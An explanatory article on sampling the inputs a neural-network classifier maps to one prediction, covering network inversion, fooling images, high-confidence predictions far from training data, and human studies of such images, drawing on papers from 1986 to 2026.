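# Generating diverse inputs that a classifier maps to one prediction

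## What the set of inputs behind one prediction is, and how it can be sampled

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a score for each class in a fixed list. Classifiers can read handwritten postcodes, sort photographs by subject or estimate whether a patient has a high risk of a heart attack. Many are neural networks, which pass the input through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sums. Training sets these weights by adjusting them over many labelled examples until the network's scores mostly agree with the labels.

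The usual way to judge a classifier is to count its correct answers on a test set, which consists of labelled examples held back from training. Another way is to choose an output, such as the label "7", and search for many different kinds of input that produce it. The older literature calls this inverting the network. If the search finds pictures that nobody would call a 7, it has exposed errors that the test score doesn't measure.

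A test set can leave out many of the inputs that a classifier maps to one prediction, because it contains almost none of the possible inputs. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, trained a small network to read printed digits on a grid of 35 pixels, using 550 training images. Even if every pixel is either black or white, there are 2^35 possible images, about 34 billion, and the network returns scores for each of them. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 70,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels in 256 shades of grey. There are 256^784 possible images in that format, a number 1,889 digits long. A classifier gives each of them one of ten labels, so at least one label covers a tenth of them or more.

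### What counts as the same output

The raw score that a classifier gives a class is a logit. Logits can be any size and sign, so a last step called softmax turns them into probabilities. With logits z₁ to z_K for K classes, the probability of class i is

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Softmax assigns each class a positive probability, and these probabilities sum to one. The probability assigned to a class is the classifier's confidence in that class, and the label is the class with the highest probability. Confidence may not match how often the classifier is right. In *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks*, Booth, Shah and colleagues (2020) cite earlier work in which modern networks gave many wrong answers with unduly high confidence.

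The preimage of an output is the set of all inputs that the function maps to it. For a classifier, "the same output" can mean four things, each stricter than the one before.

In the loosest sense, two inputs have the same prediction if the classifier gives them the same label. A label's preimage, or decision region, is the set of all inputs the classifier assigns to that label. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) call this set a class space in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*. Decision regions never overlap, and together they fill the input space.

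The set can also be defined by confidence. Booth and colleagues use the term "prediction level set" for all inputs that a classifier maps to the same full list of class probabilities, such as 0.5 for each of two classes. Other work accepts a range of probabilities. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) count an image as a success if the target digit gets a probability of at least 0.9 and every other digit gets at most 0.1.

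Requiring the same logits is stricter than requiring the same confidence, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give the first class a probability of 0.88. Softmax can therefore be undone only up to a constant. Pattichis and colleagues undo it by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average of those logarithms, which gives the one set of matching logits that averages zero.

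The strictest criterion is that inputs produce the same internal activations, the numbers that a chosen layer inside the network passes to the next. In a plain layered network, two inputs that produce the same activations at one layer also produce the same values at every later layer, including the output. Lu and colleagues used this to generate more inputs from one they had already found for a stated output. They knew the sum arriving at each unit of the first hidden layer, so they could solve linear equations for other inputs with the same sums. There are generally infinitely many such inputs when the network has more input values than hidden units.

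Each of these sets lies inside the next looser one, which determines which findings carry over between them. A claim that some kind of input exists in a stricter set also holds for the looser ones. If a picture of static matches a real photograph's activations, it also shares the photograph's logits, confidence and label, so all four sets contain such a picture. A claim about every member of a looser set also holds for the stricter ones. If every input labelled "7" had a horizontal stroke, then so would every input that shares the logits of one particular 7. Claims about what is typical don't carry over in either direction, because the strict set is usually a tiny fraction of the loose one. Most of a decision region could be static while most of the inputs that share a photograph's activations remain recognisable, or the reverse.

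### A three-pixel classifier

Take an image of three pixels, a, b and c, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a classifier with two classes. The second class always has logit 0. The first has the logit

z = 2a − b + 0c.

The classifier predicts the first label whenever z is above zero, and its confidence in that label is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). We can add a hidden layer that copies a and b, then compute z from those copies.

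| Input (a, b, c) | Logit z | Confidence | Hidden values (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.73 | (0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.73 | (1, 1) |
| (0.75, 0.5, 0.3) | 1 | 0.73 | (0.75, 0.5) |
| (0.5, 0, 0.8) | 1 | 0.73 | (0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.88 | (1, 0) |

The classifier gives all five inputs the same label. The first four also have the same logit and confidence, though one is nearly black and another nearly white. Only (0.5, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.8) also have the same hidden-layer activations.

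An invariance is a change to the input that leaves the classifier's output the same. This classifier has two kinds. One is any change to c, which has weight zero. The other is any change that raises b by twice as much as it raises a, because the two effects cancel. For example, going from (0.5, 0, 0) to (0.75, 0.5, 0) adds 0.5 to z through a and subtracts 0.5 through b. Together, the two kinds generate all the inputs with z = 1. These inputs form a flat rectangle inside the cube of possible images, with a running from 0.5 to 1, b equal to 2a − 1 and c free. The decision region is much bigger and fills three quarters of the cube.

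If every image in the test set has c = 0, the classifier gives the same answers on them as a second classifier with the logit 2a − b + 5c, so no number of such images could distinguish the two. The image (1, 1, 0.9) does distinguish them, because the first classifier has a logit of 1 there and the second has a logit of 5.5. A test set can reveal an invariance only along directions in which its images vary.

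Whether ignoring c is a fault cannot be determined from the algebra, so somebody who knows what the classes mean has to judge. The classifier is right to ignore c if it sits in a corner of the picture where nothing relevant ever appears, but if c is the pixel that distinguishes the two classes once the camera moves, ignoring it is a serious error that does not show up in the test score.

### Four routes to the inputs

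The oldest method optimises a single input. It runs a starting image through the network, measures how far the output is from the target, and computes how each pixel would have to change to reduce that error. It then changes all the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats. This is gradient descent, which is also used to train networks, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. In the three-pixel case, the gradient step always points along (2, −1, 0). From a black image, b cannot fall below zero, so only a increases and the search stops at (0.5, 0, 0). From a mid-grey image, it stops at (0.7, 0.4, 0.5).

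A second method trains a generator, a network that turns a short vector of random numbers into an image. The space of those vectors is called the latent space. Training adjusts the generator's weights, but not the classifier's, until the classifier gives the generated images the wanted label. After that, producing an image from a new vector takes very little computation. However, the generator can suffer from mode collapse, in which it produces nearly the same image for every vector. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets*, report mode collapse when they train with cross-entropy alone, the standard objective that rewards confidence in the right label. In the three-pixel case, the best attainable score has a = 1 and b = 0, so a generator that always returned (1, 0, 0) would be optimal, and the objective needs extra terms to produce diversity.

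One can also construct inputs exactly. With three pixels, pick any a from 0.5 to 1, set b = 2a − 1, and pick any c. For a real network, Pattichis and colleagues start from the wanted probabilities and work backwards, undoing softmax, then each activation function, then each layer of weights. At every layer they add a random vector from its null space (the directions in which the layer's input can change without changing its output). The activation functions must be invertible, which rules out the common ReLU, since it replaces every negative number with zero. Because the method gives up some exactness for numerical stability, they run each finished image forward through the network and reject it if the probabilities are wrong. As printed, the procedure can't generate all images with the given probabilities, although they describe it as doing so. Its formula for undoing softmax fixes one set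 of logits, and infinitely many others give the same probabilities.

Another exact method, described in *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (Suhail, Tang and Sethi, 2024), rewrites a network as a logical formula and uses a solver to find inputs that satisfy it. This produces varied inputs but takes too much computation for large networks. Labbaf and colleagues use logic for a different purpose. From a proof that an input cannot change class, they derive a formula that guarantees the same class for every input satisfying it, so they cover a continuous piece of the decision region without sampling. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer, all five variants they compared gave formulas averaging at least 209 equalities and inequalities, which are hard for a person to understand.

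The fourth route is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples a distribution through a long series of small random moves, each accepted or rejected. Booth and colleagues start with a random latent vector and score it by combining how probable the vector is with how closely the classifier's probabilities for the resulting image match the target. They then propose a small random change to the vector. If the score rises, they accept the change, and if it falls, they accept the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new score to the old. Over a long run, the chain visits inputs in proportion to their scores. An exact confidence picks out a set with no volume, like the rectangle inside the cube, so random moves would never land on it. Booth and colleagues therefore allow near misses and use one parameter to set how near they must be. The method needs only the classifier's probabilities,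 not its gradients.

### Every route carries an input distribution

Drawing a random member of the preimage requires an input distribution, which specifies how likely each input is. Booth and colleagues make the probability of drawing an input, given the wanted output, proportional to its probability under the input distribution multiplied by how well its output matches. They include the input distribution because plain optimisation doesn't guarantee that its results will resemble the data at all.

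The other methods also have an input distribution, although it usually goes unstated. In gradient descent, it depends on where the searches start, how they step and when they stop. A generator's distribution depends on its latent vectors, architecture and training objective. In exact construction, it depends on the random null-space vectors, whose spread Pattichis and colleagues set to 0.1. Giving every combination of pixel values an equal chance is also a choice rather than a neutral default, and nearly every image it produces looks like television static.

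This is why repeating an optimisation many times need not give diverse results. Gradient descent from one starting point arrives at the same place each time, and different starting points help only as far as they differ in the right respects. In the three-pixel case, c has no effect on the error, so the search never changes it, and a thousand searches from images with c = 0 would all return images with c = 0. The third pixel would be black in every result only because it was black in every starting image, but someone looking at the results might well conclude that the classifier requires it to be black.

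Experiments with real digits gave a similar result. In earlier work, Pattichis and a co-author had inverted networks by optimising from a well-chosen training image, and the results looked much like training images. The 2026 paper instead starts from random vectors, or builds images backwards with random additions. The resulting images mostly look like noise, but the networks still give the target digit a probability of at least 0.9.

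### Inverting small networks, 1986 to 2007

Lu and colleagues credit the first algorithm to Williams, whose *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error* (1986) sends the error back to the input units and adjusts them instead of the weights. His example ran a small text-to-speech network in reverse in an attempt to spell words from their sounds. Linden and Kindermann arrived at the method independently in *Inversion of multilayer nets* (1989) and noted that the solution is not unique and depends on the starting point. Their *Inversion of neural networks by gradient descent* (1990) applied the method to digit recognition. According to Suhail and colleagues, the networks in that work classified unfamiliar digits well but often failed to reject random patterns.

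In the 1990s, researchers began trying to cover the set rather than find a single point in it. Reed and Marks (1995), in *An evolutionary algorithm for function inversion and boundary marking*, spread points evenly over the surface where a function takes a chosen value. One use was in power systems, where operators want to locate the edge of the safe region so they can stay away from it. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, discards the poor ones and varies the rest, so it can hold many solutions at once. Jensen, Reed and colleagues (1999) surveyed the field in *Inversion of feedforward neural networks* and highlighted this ability. Saad and Wunsch (2006), in *Neural network explanation using inversion*, later used inversion to extract readable rules from a network, each in the form of a flat boundary through the input space.

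Lu and colleagues objected that gradient descent gives only "random" inversions, which depend mainly on the starting point and give the user little control. They instead stated a goal, such as making one input value as small as possible, and solved for the input that best met it while holding the output fixed.

Lu and colleagues first tried this on a network that sorts iris flowers into three varieties from four measurements. On 90 test flowers, it correctly classified every setosa and more than 93 per cent of each of the other two varieties. They then computed 240 inputs from its outputs for 30 test setosas, pushing each measurement to its lowest and highest possible value. Every one of the 240 had at least one measurement near zero, which no real iris has, yet the network classified them all as setosa. The test flowers could not have exposed this because they came from the same small part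 of the input space as the training flowers.

The second network classified handwritten ZIP-code digits in 256-pixel images. It was trained on 500 images, and its accuracy was low, at 78.1 and 82.9 per cent on two test sets. For each of the ten digits, Lu and colleagues minimised and then maximised the total darkness of each of 15 chosen areas. Each image took about 14 minutes to compute. None of the 300 resulting images looked to them like a handwritten digit, but the network classified every one as a digit, with the same output as for a genuine example.

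Such inputs can also serve as training data. On a toy problem with a triangular target region, Lu and colleagues retrained a network four times on its own inversions, with correct labels. The network trained on 40 random points and 56 inversions had a boundary much closer to the triangle than a network trained on 200 random points did.

### Evidence about the classifier, or about the method

The 300 ZIP-code images were generated by making some area as pale or as dark as the network's output allowed, so they were bound to look odd. They prove that the network's ten decision regions contain odd-looking images, but they give no estimate of how much of each region such images make up. A different goal would have produced different images from the same network.

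Whether a synthesised image belongs to the preimage depends only on the classifier, and anyone can check by running the image through it. How a batch of these images looks overall, such as whether they resemble noise or share some feature, depends on both the classifier and the method that made them. To separate the two influences, one can change either the classifier or the method while keeping the other fixed. The same problem affects existing examples, because a dataset has its own input distribution, set by whoever collected it.

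Pattichis and colleagues' results show how easily the two are confused. Their images for a one-layer network look somewhat like digits. Images for networks with two or more layers look random, as do those for two transformers, a more complex kind of network, and the larger transformer's images look more random than the smaller one's. The researchers attribute this trend to the complexity of the networks. That may be right, but the backward construction adds a new random vector at every layer, so the procedure itself adds more noise in a deeper network. The transformer images came from a different procedure, a root-finding search from random starts. That search works on any architecture, and running it from the same starts on all five networks would be a fairer test of the explanation.

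## Images that mean nothing to people but receive a confident label

The ZIP-code network that Lu and colleagues inverted misread about a fifth of its test digits, so its odd-looking images could be due to a weak classifier. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used two much stronger networks and searched for images that would score highly in each class. They had hoped the results would be recognisable, but most were not. They used the term "fooling images" for images that people cannot recognise but a classifier labels with high confidence.

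### Two networks and three searches

Both networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in the image. LeNet misclassified 0.94 per cent of MNIST test digits. AlexNet learned from 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, from lizards to remote controls. Its top label was wrong for 42.6 per cent of test photographs, close to the best result at the time.

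Two of the three searches were evolutionary and selected images by the classifier's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues used an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best image for every class, whereas an ordinary evolutionary search targets one class at a time. MAP-Elites scores each new image on all the classes and replaces the stored image for any class where the new one scores higher. One run returns 1,000 images, one for each class, and the best image for one class can descend from an image stored for another.

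The two evolutionary searches differed in how they encoded an image. In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own numbers, which start as random noise and change independently. In the pattern-based encoding, the search evolves a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. One change to the network alters many pixels together, so the images tend to have symmetry and repetition. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used this encoding to breed recognisable pictures by picking the ones they liked. AlexNet often gave those pictures labels related to the names people had chosen, so the encoding could produce images that both people and AlexNet recognised.

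The third search was gradient ascent, which works like gradient descent but raises the confidence instead of reducing an error.

On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99 per cent within 200 generations. The directly encoded images looked like static. The pattern-based ones had strokes, some of which recurred across 50 runs. Images labelled 1 tended to have vertical bars, and images labelled 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

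Static that received a confident label was much harder to find for ImageNet. After 20,000 generations, the directly encoded images had a median confidence of 21.59 per cent, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99 per cent. The pattern-based search reached a median of 88.11 per cent in 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3 per cent on real photographs and 86.7 per cent on those it labelled correctly. A confidence threshold is therefore little use as a filter, because one strict enough to reject half of the patterns would also reject at least half of the correctly labelled photographs.

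Nguyen and colleagues also ran gradient ascent from the average ImageNet image plus faint noise. The resulting images reached 99.99 per cent confidence for the classes tried, but were again mostly unrecognisable. When the researchers also shrank the pixel values and blurred the image at each step, more of the class became visible and the confidence fell. With the strongest blurring, many classes never reached 99 per cent. The same classifier therefore gave the same labels to static, repeating patterns and blurry textures, and the search method determined which of these a researcher saw.

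### Variety within a class, and transfer between networks

Separate evolutionary runs often produced very different images for the same class. In one run, the images for three kinds of lizard resembled each other, as did those for three kinds of small fluffy dog, but another run produced a different design for each group. The similarity within a run is partly due to MAP-Elites, since images for related classes often share an ancestor. The differences between runs are better evidence about AlexNet, because they show that its decision regions contain several kinds of high-confidence image that look unrelated.

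Many images repeated one element, such as the buttons of a remote control. When the researchers erased some of the copies by hand, the confidence often dropped slightly. They took this as a sign that such networks learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects. The experiment supports the weaker claim that extra copies raise the confidence and that an impossible layout doesn't prevent a high score. Layout could still affect how AlexNet labels ordinary photographs.

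To test whether the images exploited quirks of a single network, Nguyen and colleagues trained second copies of both networks from different random starting weights. The two AlexNet copies agreed on the label of 64.4 per cent of the images evolved on one or the other, and the LeNet copies agreed on 46.0 per cent. Both AlexNet copies gave more than 99 per cent confidence to 6.1 per cent of their images, and both LeNet copies did so for 27.3 per cent of theirs. About a fifth of the images kept their label between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture. Two networks that assigned ImageNet labels at random would agree on about one image in a thousand, so these networks must have some features in common. They were trained on the same photographs, which may explain the common features.

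Averaging the confidence of three networks with different architectures didn't prevent fooling either. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with an average confidence of at least 90 per cent for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

### Retraining with a "fooling" class

One remedy is to add the fooling images to the training data under their own label. Nguyen and colleagues did this on MNIST with 6,000 pattern-based images in an eleventh class. They then evolved new images to fool the retrained network, added 1,000 of those, and repeated the cycle until they had trained 15 networks. By the end, about a quarter of the training images were fooling images. The median confidence for newly evolved images fell to 72.52 per cent for the fourth network and 76.13 per cent for the seventh, but it recovered each time and was 99.15 per cent for the last.

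Retraining on fooling images appeared to work on ImageNet. The researchers added a class of 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the size of an ordinary class, and trained a new network on the enlarged set. The median confidence for newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. A fooling class of ordinary size did not provide this protection.

They then tested the new network on 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder. It put 45 of them in the fooling class, although it had not been trained on pictures like them. It had evidently learned to detect the style of the pattern-based encoding, whether or not the picture was recognisable. That is easier on ImageNet, where the other classes contain photographs, than on MNIST, where the real digits are also made of simple strokes. The new search used the same encoding as the old one, so the fall to 11.7 per cent is no evidence that the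 network resists static or images made by gradient ascent.

### The experiment on newer classifiers

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the evolutionary searches on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is a deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer that divides the image into square patches and combines information from all of them. They also introduced a simpler search, also called SPOOF, which starts from a black image and makes random single-pixel changes, keeping only those that raise the confidence. Like the evolutionary searches, it needs the classifier's probabilities but not its gradients. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A query is one image run through the classifier.

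| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-based, original length | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| Pattern-based, extended | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct, original length | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct, extended | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

In the AlexNet column, static again scored poorly with the original settings, but a search about six times as long, with a larger population, raised the score from 25.89 to 99.91 per cent. AlexNet had seemed to resist static in 2014 mainly because the search stopped too soon.

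Gupta and colleagues conclude that ViT-B/16 is the easiest of the three networks to fool. This holds for the static search at its original length, where the other two stayed below 30 per cent, and for SPOOF, which brought ViT-B/16 to a median of 95 per cent after 13,700 queries per class. But AlexNet was more susceptible to patterns and slightly more to the extended static search. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool with either of the older methods at 50,000 queries. We can't tell from these results whether transformers in general are easier to fool, because the comparison includes only one and the networks differ in more than their architecture.

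SPOOF's images are almost entirely black, with a median of 1.25 per cent of pixels altered for ResNet-50 and 3.62 per cent for ViT-B/16. Median confidences were high, but SPOOF didn't obtain the target label for about 11 per cent of AlexNet's classes. On ViT-B/16, the old static search needed fewer queries than SPOOF, reaching 95 per cent with about 8,000 per class.

Retraining partly protected the networks. Gupta and colleagues added a 1,001st class with 10,000 training images from each kind of search and then repeated that search. Static largely stopped fooling ResNet-50, where median confidence fell from 79.51 to 2.60 per cent, but median confidence still exceeded 99 per cent on the other two networks. For patterns, confidence fell a few points on AlexNet and ViT-B/16 and rose somewhat on ResNet-50. SPOOF, given a larger budget of 150,000 queries, again reached at least 97 per cent on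 all three.

These results look worse than the fall to 11.7 per cent in 2014, but Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network, whereas Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer. Retraining that layer can change how the network weights the features from earlier layers, but not the features themselves. Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that retraining offers no meaningful resilience is therefore too broad for their experiment.

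### Why confidence can grow without limit far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a mathematical reason to expect high confidence on some inputs that are unlike any training example. It proves a theorem about networks built from ReLU units, each of which either passes its input through unchanged or returns zero. Once we know which units are doing which, the rest of the computation is weighted sums and constants, so each logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. The possible on-off patterns divide the input space into a finite number of regions, and each logit is given by a single function of this kind within each region.

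Multiplying all of an image's pixel values by a growing number t moves the image away from the origin along a straight ray. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it, so the ray cannot return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate as t grows. The logit with the largest slope eventually exceeds all the others by a margin that grows without limit, so the confidence in its class approaches 100 per cent. This happens in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the final region.

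Suppose that two classes have the logits 0.3t + 1 and 0.1t + 4 in that last region. At t = 10, the second class leads by 5 to 4, with a confidence of 73 per cent. The two tie at t = 15. At t = 50, the logits are 16 and 9, and the first class has a confidence of 99.9 per cent. A common correction for overconfidence divides all the logits by a constant before softmax, but the first class still reaches the same confidence at a larger t. If the constant is 2, it reaches 99.9 per cent at t = 85.

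However, Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose logits depend on the distance from the input to stored training points, gives all classes nearly equal confidence far from those points.

The theorem does not by itself explain fooling images, because pixel values have a maximum, which limits how large t can get. If the brightest pixel in the example reaches its maximum at t = 10, the ray ends while the second class still leads with 73 per cent, which is consistent with the theorem. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images.

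They also tested images within the permitted pixel range. They took ReLU networks for MNIST, photographed house numbers (SVHN) and two sets of small object photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and multiplied random noise until the confidence reached 99.9 per cent. The median factor was between 1.5 and 28.1, depending on the dataset. They then lowered every pixel value above the maximum to the maximum, and at least 98.7 per cent of the resulting images still had a confidence above 95 per cent. This step moves the images off the original ray, so their high confidence is an experimental finding rather than a consequence of the theorem. With the CIFAR-10 factor of 8.1, about 88 per cent of the values end up at the maximum, which gives a nearly white picture with scattered darker spots.

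Training can reduce this confidence on noise and on images close to it. Ordinary networks had an average confidence between 46 and 83 per cent on smoothed noise images, and a search near each image raised this to almost 100 per cent on all four datasets. Hein and colleagues first trained networks to spread their confidence evenly over the classes on noise, but the search still found images with an average confidence of about 95 per cent or more on every dataset except MNIST. They then trained on the image with the highest confidence they could find near each noise sample, searching again at every training step. After this, the same search reached no more than 16 per cent on average, and accuracy on real test images hardly changed. The search went no further from the noise than training had, though, and the CIFAR-10 network remained as confident as before, at 76 per cent, on CIFAR-100 photographs,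 which show other classes of object.

### Whether the network has failed to learn the class

If AlexNet labels static as a robin, whether it has learned what a robin is depends on what we count as learning a class. If learning only means being able to sort new photographs from the same source, fooling images are no reason to doubt it. The network that Nguyen and colleagues retrained had the same 42.6 per cent error on the original test photographs as its predecessor, but its confidence in new patterns was more than 75 points lower, so skill with photographs and susceptibility to patterns can evidently vary independently.

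A stricter standard is that a classifier should give a label only to members of that class. One fooling image is enough to show that AlexNet fails this standard, but it wasn't trained to meet it. It was trained to tell 1,000 classes apart and has no output for "none of these". *Position*, a paper about detecting inputs from outside the training classes, argues more generally that a classifier trained only on its own classes can't be expected to identify such inputs, and that one trained only on cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an aeroplane.

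This explains the wrong label but not the confidence, since AlexNet's softmax output could have given each class about 0.1 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the confidence arises because a discriminative classifier, which learns only to separate classes, can assign a class far more of the input space than its real examples occupy. An image in that space and far from any boundary can then score highly without resembling the examples. They expected a generative model to do better, because it also estimates how probable the image itself is and could lower its confidence in the label when the image is improbable. Later work cited by Hein and colleagues makes this less certain, because it found that generative models can assign high probability to images from outside their training classes.

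Fooling images give some evidence about whether a network relies on the features that define a class, but only through what the images contain. The evolved baseball image has red stitching on white, which is a fair clue to a baseball. The evolved starfish image has the orange of the animal and the blue of water, which is not part of a starfish. We can infer that blue may have helped the score in this image, but not that AlexNet depends on water when it labels photographs of starfish, because a search for high confidence will use anything that raises the score, however little it matters elsewhere. The search also doesn't measure how common such images are, which takes a different kind of method.

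### Whether people can guess the label

Zhou and Firestone (2019) pointed out in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that researchers had rarely tested the assumption, also made above, that the images mean nothing to people. They ran eight experiments, five of them on images from the 2014 work. In most of these, about 200 people recruited online were told that a machine had labelled some pictures and then tried to guess the labels.

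People shown 48 pattern-based images and asked to choose between AlexNet's label and one random alternative picked AlexNet's label 74 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They also tended to prefer AlexNet's first choice to its second, such as "bagel" over "pretzel" for a round golden blob. When all 48 labels were available, 88 per cent of participants still matched AlexNet more often than chance. The result was similar when participants were asked what the picture was, with no mention of a machine. Even for eight images of static, 81 per cent of participants matched AlexNet more often than chance.

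Zhou and Firestone explain this by distinguishing between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. People can draw this distinction, but a classifier has to choose the best label on its list, and so did the participants. On this account, "bagel" is a sensible answer given the labels available to AlexNet. Zhou and Firestone acknowledge that people would probably not name the objects without a list of labels.

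Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, first objected to how agreement between people and AlexNet had been counted. With 48 images and 48 labels, a participant who matched AlexNet on two images counted as above chance. By that measure, 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would agree with AlexNet. Average agreement with 48 labels was about 10 per cent, well above the 2 per cent expected from guessing, but none of the 335 participants matched AlexNet on half of the images. A few images accounted for much of the agreement, including one labelled as a chain-link fence that clearly resembles one. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

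In one of their new experiments, people chose among four labels for each of ten images. They chose the network's label 49.8 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 28.5 per cent of the time when the alternatives shared some visible feature with the image. Chance was 25 per cent. A glowing orange curve, for example, could be a volcano, a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. The features in these images let people narrow down the options but rarely identify the network's answer.

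AlexNet's confidence in "volcano" was above 99 per cent, even though it had the same alternative labels available as people did, along with all its others. Resemblance can explain why it picked a label that fits the picture, but not why it gave almost no probability to other labels that people found about equally fitting. This holds even if the researchers chose those alternatives to be difficult.

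Agreement depended on how the images were made. It was at chance for the directly encoded MNIST images and for the fresh static that Dujmović and colleagues generated against AlexNet and another network. Agreement was not significantly above chance for any single static image. So at least some fooling images mean nothing to people, even when they can see the label, while others contain a visible part of the class. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) later found that small changes to photographs can influence people as well as networks, but those experiments began with pictures of real things.

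Dujmović and colleagues also tested 20 images that at least nine of ten ImageNet networks labelled the same way. If networks and people relied on the same features, people should have found these images' labels the easiest to guess. Any two of the networks agreed on more than 90 per cent of the images, but a person and a network agreed on only about 10 per cent when the alternative labels shared features with the image.

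## Training a generator to produce varied inputs for every class

A trained generator can keep producing images from new latent vectors, whereas the searches for fooling images had to start again for each new batch. Suhail and Sethi designed their method, network inversion, to make the generator's images differ from one another. It also works on networks with ReLU units, unlike the backward construction of Pattichis and colleagues.

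### How the label enters the generator

Suhail and Sethi train an ordinary convolutional classifier and then freeze its weights. The generator takes a latent vector and enlarges it, layer by layer, into an image of 28 by 28 or 32 by 32 pixels. They train the generator by backpropagating the error in the classifier's output for that image through the frozen weights.

The generator also needs an input that specifies the class. This is usually a learned code for each label, but Suhail and Sethi found that this gave too little variety. They instead draw one random number per class from a normal distribution and apply softmax to the list. The position of the largest number is the label. With three classes, the draw (1.2, −0.3, 0.4) becomes (0.60, 0.13, 0.27), and (0.5, 0.3, −1.0) becomes (0.49, 0.40, 0.11). Both are codes for the first class, and each class has an unlimited number of them.

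The generator receives the label again halfway through, when the growing grid has as many rows and columns as there are classes. This time the label is a matrix of the same size, with ones in the label's row and column and zeros elsewhere (19 ones for ten classes). The matrix reveals the label, so one argument in Suhail and colleagues' longer paper of November 2024 doesn't apply to the combined design, which produced their results. They argue that the random vector improves exploration of the input space because it conceals the label, so the generator can't settle on a solution until it has learned the code.

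The generator also uses heavy dropout, which sets a random share of its internal values to zero on each training pass, so the same latent vector produces a somewhat different image each time.

### Why cross-entropy alone leads to mode collapse

For a single image, the cross-entropy loss is −log q, where q is the classifier's confidence in the intended label. The loss is 0.69 when q is 50 per cent and 0.001 when q is 99.9 per cent. The loss for a batch is the average over its images, and each image's loss depends only on its own q.

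Suppose the generator has found one image that the classifier labels "3" with 99.9 per cent confidence. Returning that image for every latent vector gives an average loss of 0.001. A thousand different images with the same confidence would give the same loss, so the loss doesn't reward variety. Searching for other images may even raise the loss, because the classifier may be less confident about the images produced along the way. The gradient also shrinks as confidence approaches 100 per cent, so further training does little to move the generator away from the first image.

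*Large-Scale Generative Data-Free Distillation* (2020) proposes a similar explanation for why a generator produced realistic cars that were all red. It divides the classes among several generators to address this. *DeGAN* (2019) also lists mode collapse as one of the problems of training a generator against a fixed classifier.

### The terms of the loss

Suhail and Sethi add terms that depend on the random vector and on how the images in a batch relate to each other. The full loss is

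L = α·KL + β·CE + γ·Cosine + δ·Orthogonality,

where the Greek letters are weights that the researchers choose. The short paper uses the first three terms, and the longer one adds the fourth. In the table, p is the random vector, q is the classifier's list of probabilities, y is the label and N is the number of images in the batch.

| Term | Formula | Smallest when |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k), over all classes k | the classifier's probabilities equal the random vector |
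| Cross-entropy | −log q_y | the classifier is certain of the label |
| Cosine similarity | Σ cos θ_ij / (N(N − 1)), over all i ≠ j | the images' features point in different directions |
| Orthogonality | Σ (G_ij − I_ij)² / N², over all i and j | the features are at right angles and have length one |

The KL divergence term favours images that leave the classifier unsure, because with ten classes the largest number in the random vector is typically about 0.3. This conflicts with cross-entropy, which favours certainty. The two terms together are smallest when the classifier's probabilities equal a weighted average of the random vector and the one-hot label vector. If the random vector's largest entry is 0.3, the confidence at this minimum is 0.65 with equal weights and 0.94 with the weights the group used in later work (0.1 for KL and 1 for cross-entropy). The KL term therefore spreads the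 images over different prediction level sets within one decision region, but it does not vary the images within a level set.

The cosine term is meant to keep the generated images varied. It compares images by their features, which are their activations in the classifier's last fully connected layers. The cosine of two feature vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The term averages this similarity over all pairs of images, so it is 1 if the images are identical and 0.8 for three images with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

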